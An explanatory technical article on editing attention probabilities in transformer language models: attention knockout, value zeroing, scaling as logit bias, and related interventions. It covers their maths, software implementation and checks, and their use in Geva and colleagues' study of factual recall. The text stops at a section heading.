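# Attention knockout and direct editing of attention probabilities in transformers

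## Attention probabilities and what it means to edit them

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of small units, usually pieces of text, and computes a vector for each. Widely used language models are transformers, and they generate text by repeatedly predicting the next unit. Attention is the operation by which one position in the sequence takes in information from others. For each position, it produces a row of numbers between zero and one that sum to one, and each number is the share that one position contributes. These shares, called attention probabilities, are held in memory as a table while the model runs. Researchers can read the table, and they can also overwrite entries and let the model continue from there to find out which connections a prediction depends on or to change how the model behaves.

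### From tokens to a prediction

The units are called tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", an example that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, use for a fact that a model completes with "Apple". Suppose that each word is one token, so that the prompt has five positions. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the five vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (a small network, usually abbreviated MLP), and both add their output to the vector that is already there:

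$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a_i^{\ell}$ and $m_i^{\ell}$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position, where the token is "by", to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

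The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but that all layers read from and add to. A layer's output stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it.

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and adds its own output to the residual stream, so a researcher can edit one head without changing the others in the same layer.

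### The attention formula

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the formula that these models still use. A head multiplies each incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ gives a score, the attention logit:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & j \le i \\ -\infty & j > i \end{cases}$$

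A softmax over each row turns the logits into attention weights, and the head adds up the values in those proportions and writes the result to the stream through an output matrix:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The query position $i$ is the token that reads, and the key position $j$ is the token it reads from. Geva and colleagues call the reading token the "source", while Elhage and colleagues use that word for the token it reads from. The query and key vectors each have $d_k$ coordinates. If these coordinates have roughly unit variance, the raw dot product has variance of order $d_k$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that large products would push the softmax toward an all-or-nothing choice early in training. The dot product is divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to prevent this.

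$M$ is the causal mask. Its minus-infinity entries become zero under the exponential, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The table $A$ for one head on one input is that head's attention pattern, and a single query-key connection in one head of one layer is an edge. For the five-token prompt, each pattern has 15 unmasked entries. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small open model with 16 layers of 32 heads, therefore has 7,680 edges on this prompt, any of which can be edited.

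In a standard transformer, attention is "the only module that communicates information between positions", as Geva and colleagues put it. The starting vector depends on one token, the MLP processes each position separately, and the final scores come from one position's vector. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers. It can predict the next token only from the present one, so the best it can learn is which words tend to follow which. Without attention, the final position of the example would hold information only about "by", and "Apple" would be no more likely than after any other sentence ending in that word.

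Any information the model uses from "Beats Music" must therefore reach "by" through attention edges, either directly or through other tokens. For example, "owned" may attend to "Music" in an early layer, and "by" may attend to "owned" in a later one. Cutting only the direct edges leaves this indirect path open.

### Routing and content

Queries and keys determine where a head reads, which is its routing. Values and the output matrix determine what it copies from there, which is its content. Elhage and colleagues show that the two come apart in the algebra, because the head's output equals

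$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

The table $A$ only mixes vectors across positions, and the matrix $W_O W_V$ only transforms the vector at each position. Suppose we run a model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. If the model has only attention layers (no MLPs) and we ignore normalization, the output scores of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the softmax was the only nonlinear step.

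The separation between routing and content holds for one head on one input. In a deeper model, the content that an early head writes goes into the queries and keys of later heads, so changing it can alter later routing. Training may also couple routing and content. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues decomposed the attention of an 18-layer model into simpler features. Features learned while accounting for movement between positions were easier to interpret than features learned first and then moved through a head, and the researchers concluded that routing and content are probably coupled. This result is preliminary, but if it holds, forcing a head to read from an unusual position also passes unusual content through a matrix that training fitted to something else.

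An attention sink is a token, often the first in the input, that receives a lot of attention from many query positions but carries little relevant information. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian et al., 2023) introduced the term and attributed sinks to the softmax, which makes each row of attention probabilities sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful.

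### Looking and overwriting

Suppose a head shows a weight of 0.6 from "by" to "Beats". The head may be fetching the company's name. But "Beats" is also the first token, so the weight may only reflect its position. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 98% for the share of heads in which the first token frequently gets the largest weight, in LLaMA and other common models. The weight alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It gives the share of a value vector that the head takes, but not how large that vector is or whether any later layer uses it. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in vision transformers that look alike in the attention pattern. Some have a value near zero, which in effect switches the head off, and others send a sizable shared vector to every position.

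*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested the often-assumed link between attention and importance by changing the attention weights in trained text classifiers and recording how the predictions changed. Larger weights tended to matter more, but the relationship was noisy, and in many cases a ranking by gradients predicted the effects better. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports a starker mismatch in a model whose input positions correspond to whole numbers. The position for 31 had the largest causal effect on the output but received almost no attention, while 11, one of the two most attended positions, was not among the ten with the largest effects. The paper measured these effects by overwriting internal activations rather than attention weights, so its results show that attention is a poor guide to importance in this model, but not what editing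 the attention weights would have done.

Overwriting an attention weight, unlike just reading it, is an intervention in the sense that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines precisely. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes it from the others. A hard intervention replaces the mechanism of a chosen variable with a constant and leaves all other mechanisms alone; a soft intervention replaces it with a different function. In a transformer, the variables include the queries, logits, weights and values, and the mechanisms are the formulas above. If a researcher sets $A_{ij}$ to 0.9 by hand, the query and the key no longer influence it, while everything after it follows the usual formulas. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on tracing errors in medical image-and-text models, writes that the intervention "severs all incoming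 arrows while preserving downstream equations". Observation leaves those incoming influences in place, so a weight and the probability of the right answer can rise and fall together without the weight affecting the answer. For example, a famous company might both attract a large attention weight and make the right answer likely by some other route.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that causal explanation requires a surgical intervention, and that nobody can intervene on attention while keeping all other variables the same. They are right that the values of other variables change, since editing a weight in layer 10 will generally change the vectors and attention patterns of later layers. But by definition, a surgical intervention only requires the other mechanisms to stay fixed, and in software they do. Geiger and colleagues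 stress that researchers can measure and manipulate the parts of a network with perfect precision, unlike those of brains or economies. The objection is stronger within a single row of attention probabilities, because they sum to one. A researcher cannot lower one probability without either raising others or giving up the sum, so every edit involves a decision about the rest of the row. Even a precise edit may also produce a state unlike any the model reaches by itself.

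### Measuring the effect

Let $P$ be the model's next-token probabilities before the edit and $P'$ those after it. Let $r$ be the right answer, "Apple", and $r'$ a wrong one, such as "Google".

The simplest measure of an edit's effect is the change in answer probability, $P'(r) - P(r)$. Many papers divide this by $P(r)$ to get a relative change. The two are easy to confuse. A fall from 0.5 to 0.2 is a drop of 30 percentage points, but a relative drop of 60%. Geva and colleagues report relative changes.

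The logit difference, $z_r - z_{r'}$, compares the model's scores for the two answers before the final softmax. (These output logits score candidate tokens and are separate from attention logits.) Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric most. Heads and MLPs add their contributions to the residual stream, and these contributions add up roughly linearly in the output logits. In contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. Its weakness is that a change in either logit can change it. An edit that damages the model generally flattens all scores and pulls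 the difference toward zero, which could be mistaken for the loss of a specific route, so checking the two logits separately is useful.

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer still comes out on top. It is often what a user cares about, but it registers nothing until an edit pushes the answer over a threshold, and a head that contributes a real but modest part can look irrelevant. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions as wholes:

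$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, P') = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{P'(t)}$$

This measure is zero only if the edit changed nothing in the output, and it grows with any change, including changes unrelated to who owns Beats Music. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several readouts, since they take little compute and the differences between them are informative.

### The edits

| Edit | What the researcher does | What it would ask of "Beats Music is owned by" |
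|---|---|---|
| Block | Sets chosen attention logits to minus infinity | Does "Apple" survive if "by" cannot read from "Beats" or "Music" in certain layers? |
| Zero | Keeps the weights but replaces the value vector with zeros | Does the answer need what "Music" supplies, with the head still pointing there? |
| Scale | Multiplies chosen attention weights by a factor | Does "Apple" become likelier if the company's name gets a larger share? |
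| Add a bias | Adds a constant to chosen attention logits | How strong a push toward the name does it take to change the answer? |
| Replace | Writes in a pattern of the researcher's own design | Would an even average over the five tokens serve as well? |
| Freeze | Holds the weights from the unedited run while changing something else | If noise corrupts "Beats", how much of the harm remains when every head still reads where it did? |
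| Patch | Writes in weights from a different input | Does the answer stay "Apple" under the pattern from "YouTube Music is owned by"? |

Geva and colleagues named blocking "attention knockout". Like the causal mask, it sets the chosen attention scores to negative infinity before the softmax, which then redistributes the lost weight among the remaining key positions (renormalization). Value zeroing avoids this redistribution because it sets a token's value vector to zero and leaves that layer's attention probabilities unchanged. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) uses value zeroing because changing a token's input vector would also change its query and key, and therefore the attention pattern under study.

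Attention steering usually scales attention or adds a bias to try to change a model's behavior without retraining. If the behavior doesn't change, attention may have little influence on it, or the edit may have moved little attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) therefore verifies that 16–24% of the attention has shifted before testing whether the model behaves differently.

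*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) replaces the attention of every head with uniform attention, so that models with different numbers of specialized heads all undergo the same treatment. Freezing has no effect by itself, since a model rerun with its own recorded attention probabilities gives the same output. It is used to keep the attention pattern fixed while the content changes.

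Patching in the attention pattern from the YouTube prompt, assuming that both prompts split into the same number of tokens, changes how much attention each position receives but not the content at those positions. The word "YouTube" never enters the computation, so it would be surprising if the output switched to "Google". *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, uses a related design, but takes the weights from another step of the model's work instead of another input. It keeps the total attention on the image fixed and changes only how that total spreads, using either the transplanted distribution or a random one of equal sharpness. The random version separates the effect of attending to the right places from the effect of attending narrowly.

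## What a single edit does to a head's output

Blocking an attention edge and zeroing the source token's value vector both stop a head from copying that token's content, but they produce different head outputs. The difference can be large, and it can be calculated from the attention formula alone.

### Blocking and zeroing

Take one head at one query position, and split the key positions into those a researcher wants to cut off and all the others. Let $m$ be the total attention weight on the cut-off positions, $a$ the attention-weighted average of their value vectors, and $b$ the same average for the others. Before the output matrix, the head computes

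$$o = m\,a + (1-m)\,b$$

Attention knockout renormalizes the other weights in proportion, so the output becomes $b$. Value zeroing removes only the term $m\,a$, which leaves $(1-m)\,b$. The edits therefore change the output by

$$\Delta_{\text{knockout}} = m\,(b-a), \qquad \Delta_{\text{zero}} = -m\,a$$

The output matrix is linear, so these changes reach the residual stream as $W_O\,\Delta$. If both groups of tokens supply the same average value, knockout doesn't change the head's output, even at $m = 0.9$. Value zeroing has no effect if the cut-off tokens have an average value of zero. Setting an attention weight to zero after the softmax, while leaving the rest of the row alone, gives the same output for that query position as value zeroing, because $A_{ij}v_j$ is zero either way.

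Consider a head with three keys whose values are single numbers. An attention sink has weight 0.6 and value 0, the target (the token under study) has weight 0.3 and value 2, and another token has weight 0.1 and value 1.

| Edit | Weights on sink, target, other | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7 | |
| Block the target | 0.857, 0, 0.143 | 0.143 | −0.557 |
| Zero the target's value | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
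| Block the sink | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 | +1.05 |
| Zero the sink's value | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Double the target's weight, then renormalize | 0.462, 0.462, 0.077 | 1.0 | +0.3 |

The two edits give nearly the same result for the target, because most of the freed weight goes to a sink that contributes nothing. They give completely different results for the sink. The head copied nothing from the sink, whose value is zero, yet blocking it multiplies the other two weights by 2.5 and produces the largest change in the table. A researcher who ran only the knockout could easily conclude that the sink holds important information. The same difference occurs in real models, as a later section describes.

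Value zeroing is also additive within a head, unlike knockout. Zeroing the target lowers the output by 0.6, zeroing the other token lowers it by 0.1, and zeroing both lowers it by 0.7. Knocking them out one at a time lowers the output by 0.557 and 0.033, but knocking out both lowers it by 0.7, since all the weight then falls on the sink. Single-token knockout scores therefore don't add up to the effect of knocking out the whole group, even at the head's own output.

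### Where zero lies

Adding 1 to all three values raises the unedited output from 0.7 to 1.7, and each knockout changes the output by the same amount as before. But zeroing the target's value now lowers the output by 0.9 instead of 0.6, and zeroing the sink's value lowers it by 0.6 instead of leaving it unchanged. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, prove in general that adding the same vector to every value changes the error from deleting weights, but not the error from deleting them and renormalizing.

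Each row of attention probabilities sums to one, so if all the values share a component, the head outputs it in full whatever its attention pattern. That component therefore carries no information about which token the head attended to. GPT-2 and BERT, for example, add a learned bias vector to every value. Value zeroing removes a share $m$ of this bias along with the token's own content, so part of the measured effect may be unrelated to the token.

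The effect of value zeroing can depend on the software version. TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing the internals of language models, can move the value bias into the bias that the model adds after the output matrix. This doesn't change the output of the unedited model or of any knockout, but value zeroing no longer removes the value bias. Older versions of the library made this conversion on loading, while version 3 makes it only on request, so the same value-zeroing code can give different numbers for GPT-2 depending on the version.

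### Value zeroing as a measure of influence

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced value zeroing in 2023 to score how much one token contributes to another token's vector within a layer. For query position $i$ and key position $j$, the method sets $v_j$ to zero in all heads of the layer and computes the rest of the layer, including the MLP. The score is the cosine distance between the resulting vector at $i$ and the original one. Repeating this for every pair gives a table of the same shape as an attention pattern, but its entries also reflect the size of the values, the residual stream and the MLP.

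The experiments used BERT and two similar models, which read text in both directions and fill in a missing word. Each test sentence had one cue word that determined the missing word. In "Jeffrey has not passed ___ museums", for example, "museums" requires "these" rather than "this". BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases, so it must have used the cue somewhere. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports that in every layer, value zeroing put more of its score on the cue words than other methods for measuring context mixing did, and that raw attention weights did worse than random numbers.

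This comparison assumes that a better method will point to the cue more strongly in every layer, but a layer might not use the cue. A second test partly answers that objection. The researchers separately measured how easily they could extract the relevant information from each layer's vectors, and these measurements correlated with the value-zeroing scores.

### Scaling a weight is adding to its logit

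Suppose a researcher multiplies each attention weight in a row by a factor $c_j$ and then renormalizes. The old softmax denominator cancels, which leaves

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{c_j A_{ij}}{\sum_k c_k A_{ik}} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + \log c_j)}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik} + \log c_k)}$$

Multiplying a weight by $c$ and renormalizing is the same edit as adding $\log c$ to its attention logit. Doubling the weight before renormalizing adds about 0.69 to the logit, and halving it subtracts the same amount. As $c$ approaches zero, $\log c$ approaches minus infinity, so knockout is the extreme case of scaling down.

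If all the keys in a group with total weight $m$ get the same factor, the group's new weight and the change in the head's output are

$$m' = \frac{c\,m}{1 - m + c\,m}, \qquad \Delta = (m' - m)(a - b)$$

In the table above, doubling the target's weight gives it a share of 0.462 instead of 0.6, because renormalization removes part of the increase. The amount of attention a factor moves also depends on the target's initial share. With $c = 10$, a share of 0.01 grows to 0.092, a share of 0.5 to 0.909, and a share of 0.99 to 0.999. A fixed bias therefore has little effect on a head that already gives the chosen text almost none or almost all of its attention. The steering methods in later sections build on this equivalence and differ in how they choose the factor and the heads.

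The equivalence holds only with renormalization. Without it, the output changes by $(c-1)\,m\,a$, the same change as multiplying the value vectors by $c$. Changing the logits of a standard softmax cannot produce this result, because the weights always sum to one.

Some models use the equivalence in training. *Mask2Cause* (Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani, 2026) trains a transformer to infer which time series help predict which others. For each pair of series, the model learns a gate between 0 and 1 and adds $\log(\text{gate} + \delta)$ to the attention logit. A gate near 1 has almost no effect, while a gate of 0 still lets a little attention through because the small constant $\delta$ keeps the logarithm finite. The model can adapt to its gates throughout training, whereas a knockout is applied to a model that was trained without it.

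### Deleting the small weights

Experiments by Mudarisov and colleagues show how much renormalization matters in full-size language models. At every layer, head and query position, they kept the $N$ largest attention weights, set the others to zero, and let the model compute everything downstream from the edited values. They then looked for the smallest $N$ that kept the average prediction loss (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) within a set margin of the unedited model's. For three models, they repeated the procedure with renormalization. They also tried ranking the weights after multiplying each by the length of its value vector.

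The table gives the number of tokens each model needed to stay within 5% of its normal loss on 1,024-token passages of web text.

| Model | Ranked by weight, deletion only | Ranked by weight, renormalized | Ranked by weight × value length, deletion only | Ranked by weight × value length, renormalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 226 | 7 | 227 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 15 | 31 | 24 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 8 | 14 | 14 |

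Gemma-7B appears to need over 200 tokens per read when the other tokens are simply deleted, but only seven when the kept weights are also renormalized. If the kept weights sum to $M$, deletion removes $(1-M)$ times the average value of the discarded tokens, whereas renormalization leaves an error of $(1-M)$ times the difference between the discarded and kept averages. When those averages are similar, renormalization removes most of the error. The low-weight tokens in Gemma-7B therefore probably mattered mainly because deleting them shrank the head's output, and much less because of their specific content.

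The researchers could not confirm that the runs with and without renormalization used identical passages, but a difference in passages would not explain a gap as large as 226 versus 7. The figure of 226 also doesn't describe a typical head. Limiting only Gemma-7B's first layer to 128 tokens per read raised the loss by 70.9%, and limiting a single head in that layer raised it by 62.1% in a smaller sample. The newer Gemma-2-9B needed only 12 tokens under plain deletion.

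The choice of edit also affects conclusions about long inputs. One question-answering test kept a single supporting fact fixed and surrounded it with increasing amounts of irrelevant text. Under deletion, the number of tokens Gemma-7B needed rose from 64 with no added text to 760 with about 4,000 tokens of it. With renormalization, the number was 32 in both cases, although at a looser tolerance it still rose from 8 to 32. The deletion result alone would look like strong evidence that irrelevant text makes a model depend on more tokens.

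Renormalizing doesn't always help. With the second ranking, by weight times value length, and a 10% margin, Mistral-7B required 9 tokens under deletion and 11 with renormalization. The three-token example may show why. This ranking discards the sink first because its value is zero. Deletion then leaves the output unchanged at 0.7, but renormalization raises it to 1.75. Ranking by weight alone keeps the sink and the target, and gives 0.6 under deletion and 0.667 with renormalization, both close to the original. Applying this explanation to the real models is conjecture, but it fits the table. With renormalization, the second ranking required more tokens than the first in all three models.

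### Getting at the weights

A researcher can overwrite attention weights only if the program stores them, and fast implementations don't. A layer with 32 heads and an input of 8,192 tokens has about 2.1 billion attention weights, which take up 4.3 gigabytes at two bytes each. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention avoid storing the full table of weights by computing the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum one small block at a time in fast on-chip memory, and they output only the final sum. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the documentation for a widely used library of open models, contrasts these kernels with the basic "eager" implementation, which writes the full table to memory and is slower.

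| Edit | Acts on | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Block; add a bias; scale and renormalize | Logits | Additive mask or FlexAttention |
| Zero a value for all query positions | Value vectors | Change them before the kernel runs |
| Zero a value for one query position; scale without renormalizing; replace, freeze or patch a pattern | Weights after the softmax | Eager attention |

Users can supply their own additive mask, the $M$ in the attention formula. An entry of 0 keeps an edge, minus infinity blocks it, and any other number acts as a bias. Hugging Face warns against the common mistake of writing 1 for "keep" and 0 for "block", as in other kinds of mask. Neither value blocks an edge, and a 1 only multiplies the edge's weight by about 2.7 before renormalization. A custom additive mask also applies equally to all heads. FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that compiles user-written rules into a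 fused kernel, allows rules that depend on the head as well as the query and key positions. FlashAttention-2 accepts neither kind of custom mask in Hugging Face's library.

The $\log c$ bias in the derivation belongs after the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If $d_k$ is 128 and the code adds $\log 2$ before the division, the weight grows by a factor of only 1.06 instead of 2. Some models also limit their attention logits to a fixed range (softcapping), which shrinks a bias added before that step. Mudarisov and colleagues made their edits after these steps.

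Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama-3.2-1B has 32 query heads in each layer but only eight sets, so four heads share each set. Each query head still has its own attention pattern, so a researcher can edit one head's attention weights without changing the others. But zeroing a shared value vector changes all four heads that use it. To zero it for a single head, the code has to change that head's copy, which the model makes just before the weighted sum.

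### Reading the prompt and generating

A language model processes the whole prompt in one pass, and each head computes a row of attention weights for every token. The model then generates one token at a time, caching the keys and values of earlier tokens so that each step computes only one new row per head. For "Beats Music is owned by", each head's attention pattern has five rows and five columns. When the model then processes "Apple", the pattern has one row and six columns, so code that edits row 5 fails because that row doesn't exist.

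An edit made while the model processes the prompt can still affect generation after the researcher removes it. Changing attention in layer 10 changes the vectors that enter layer 11 and later layers, which changes the keys and values those layers cache. The model then attends to the altered entries when it generates each token. The cached keys and values of layer 10 itself stay the same, because the model computes them before the edit takes effect.

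If an edit starts only after the prompt pass, "owned" may already have read "Beats", and the cache holds the result. But blocking the edges from "by" to "Beats Music" only during the prompt pass doesn't stop generated tokens from reading the name directly. To prevent that, the edit must also run at each generation step. nnsight, a library for editing PyTorch models, provides a loop over these steps, and in Hugging Face's library a researcher can replace the function that builds masks during generation. Reusing a cache from an unedited run defeats any edit to the prompt, since the model never processes those tokens again.

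### Software for editing attention

TransformerLens uses hooks, which are functions that run at named points in the model and can read or replace the values there. *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists one hook for the attention logits (`hook_attn_scores`) and another for the weights after the softmax (`hook_pattern`). The page lists a batch dimension for the logits but not for the weights, so an index written for one can edit the wrong axis of the other.

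Version 3 of TransformerLens wraps the original Hugging Face models of more than 50 architectures, where earlier versions reimplemented each model and risked small deviations. For Llama, Gemma, Qwen and similar models, it still recomputes attention step by step so that hooks can act before and after the softmax. Its basic attention wrapper hooks only the input and output of the original module, according to the library's reference pages. Researchers should therefore check that a supported model's attention weights can be edited.

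With nnsight, a researcher writes an edit as ordinary Python, and the library runs it when the model reaches the step being edited. The library can access variables inside a module, including the attention weights, and can run the same code on remote servers for models too large to host locally. But Hugging Face model families use different names for the same parts, so code written for one may fail on another. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) addresses this by adding a layer on top of nnsight that uses the same names for all supported families. It lets users read and set attention probabilities after they switch to eager attention.

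This access is fragile because nnterp finds the weights by the name of a variable in Hugging Face's code, and a new release may change that name. The 2025 paper also lists four model families, including gpt-oss, for which work on this access was unfinished. Dumas describes how one update to Hugging Face's library changed the format of layer outputs in Llama and Qwen models and caused silent errors in many interpretability experiments.

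### Checking that the edit works

The most useful check is an edit that should change nothing. A researcher runs the full editing code with no blocked edges, a bias of 0, or a scaling factor of 1, and compares the output with the unedited model's. Both runs should use the same attention implementation, since eager and fused versions round differently. Mudarisov and colleagues ran their deletion code with $N$ set to the full input length and found no difference in loss.

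This check also catches missing masks. If a user adds a custom attention function to Hugging Face's library without a matching mask function, the library passes no mask, and tokens may attend to later positions. The model still runs, so a researcher could mistake the damage for an effect of the edit.

Each row of attention weights should sum to one after a knockout or a renormalized scaling, and to one minus the deleted weight after plain deletion. The expected sums are different in a few models. The gpt-oss models, for example, include an extra learned logit in each softmax that corresponds to no token, so the weights on the tokens sum to less than one even without an edit.

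Setting every weight in a row to zero causes worse trouble. Sample code in nnterp's *Advanced Features* sets all weights on the first token to zero and divides each row by its new sum. The first query position can attend only to itself, so its row sums to zero and the division is undefined. In the next layer, every later position computes a logit against the resulting undefined vector, and the error spreads through the whole output. Leaving the first row unedited avoids this. Knocking out a position's only available key fails in the same way.

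Reading the attention pattern back after the edit should show a weight of exactly zero on every blocked edge. A stricter test is to block every edge from later positions to "Beats" in all heads and layers, then replace "Beats" with another single token. The output at "by" should stay exactly the same, and any difference means that a route is still open. Positions before the edited query position should never change, because information in a causal model doesn't flow from later positions to earlier ones.

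Finally, check that an edit expected to matter changes the output. If the code modifies a copy of the attention weights, or hooks a point that the model never reaches, the output stays the same and the edge can wrongly appear unimportant. nnterp therefore tests that interventions affect the output when it loads a model. An edit can also remain active when it shouldn't. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* notes that hooks added by hand persist until the user removes them, so a later "unedited" run may still contain the edit, in which case comparing the two runs will show no effect.

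## Attention knockout and the recall of facts

Geva and colleagues devised attention knockout to study how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They blocked the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") or the relation (ownership) at different layers to find where the prediction depends on each connection.

### The procedure

1. Run the unedited model and record the probability of the right answer.
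2. Take the last token, "by", as the query position and choose a set of key positions: the subject tokens ("Beats", "Music"), the other earlier tokens ("is", "owned"), or "by" itself.
3. Choose a layer $\ell$ and a window of $k$ layers around it. In every head of those layers, set the attention logits from the query position to the chosen key positions to minus infinity.
4. Run the edited model and compute the relative change in the answer's probability.
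5. Slide the window up one layer and repeat until it has passed through the whole model.

Plotting the average change against $\ell$ gives one curve for each set of key positions. A dip marks layers where the prediction depends on those edges. The GPT-2 model in the study has 48 layers with 25 heads each, so a nine-layer window that blocks attention from "by" to "Beats" and "Music" removes 450 edges.

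The prompts came from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, each with a subject, a relation and an attribute. Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. This selection is reasonable, because an edit can't remove a correct answer that the model never gave, but it limits the results to successful recall. They used windows of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J.

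### Two drops at different depths

Blocking the subject tokens in the middle-upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the non-subject tokens in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. The non-subject tokens had their effect in earlier layers than the subject tokens whether the subject came at the start of the prompt or later.

Part of both drops is unrelated to the subject or the relation, because GPT-2 and GPT-J lose probability whenever the last position can't attend to the first token, whatever that token is. This is likely because the first token acts as an attention sink, and blocking it renormalizes attention over the remaining tokens. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, blocking the non-subject tokens around layers 5–20 lowered the probability by about 20% with the first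 position blocked and by less than 5% with it open. The two peaks remained in the same order, but 40% is probably closer to the effect of blocking the subject's own content.

To narrow down which subject token matters, the researchers then blocked attention to all subject positions except one. The prediction usually stayed the same if the last subject token was left unblocked, but its probability typically fell by 50–100% if only the first or the next-to-last was. This is because the causal mask lets "Music" attend to "Beats" but not the other way round, so only the last subject token can represent the whole name.

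### The three-step account of recall

Geva and colleagues concluded from these and other experiments that recall has three steps. The model enriches the last subject token with facts about the subject, passes the relation to the last position, and uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the enriched subject. Different kinds of evidence support these steps.

The evidence for the enrichment step comes from methods other than attention knockout. The researchers converted the vector at the last subject token into scores over the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the MLP outputs at that position for ten consecutive early layers reduced the share by about 88% in GPT-2, while zeroing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.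 Converting a middle-layer vector into vocabulary scores gives only an approximation of its content, and a rough one in early layers.

Most of the evidence for the second step comes from knockout, with some support from a gradient analysis. In this experiment, the "relation" means all non-subject tokens before the last token. The early drop therefore shows that the last position depends on something from those tokens, but it doesn't show that this is a representation of ownership.

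For the third step, knockout shows when the last position reads from the subject, and a separate test examines what information it gets. The researchers converted the output of each attention layer at the last position into vocabulary scores and checked whether the top token matched the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, it matched in at least one attention layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. In those attention cases, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention wasn't just copying the strongest association. Blocking the subject tokens lowered the share of prompts with a match in attention from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking the non-subject tokens lowered it to 31.5%.

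In GPT-2, the figure was 44.4% when the last position could attend only to itself and the last subject token, compared with 32.8% when it could attend to everything except those two. This suggests that the important information is at these two positions. In GPT-J, however, the first figure was lower than the second, at 34.8% against 40.3%. Leaving only two positions open usually blocks the first token as well, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

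### Knockout and causal tracing

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an older way to study the same prompts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, describe the steps. The researcher first runs the model normally and saves its internal vectors. A second run adds noise to the subject's starting vectors, with a size of three standard deviations, which usually ruins the answer. The researcher then repeats the noisy run but restores one saved vector, at one position and layer, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

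$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{noisy, one vector restored}}(r) - P_{\text{noisy}}(r)$$

According to Geva and colleagues, causal tracing tests where information is located, and knockout tests where it propagates. Suppose that the vector at "Music" contains the information from "Beats" by layer 5, and that "by" reads from "Music" around layer 30. Restoring the vector at "Music" at any layer from 5 to 30 should recover the prediction "Apple", because later layers can recompute whatever depends on that vector. Knocking out the edge from "by" to "Music" should harm the prediction only around layer 30. Knockout therefore shows where the model uses the information, within the wide range of layers in which causal tracing shows it is available.

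The methods also support different conclusions. A successful restoration shows that one vector is enough to recover the answer in a damaged run. Knockout removes an edge from an otherwise normal run, so if this harms the prediction, the answer depends on that edge.

### Choosing the window

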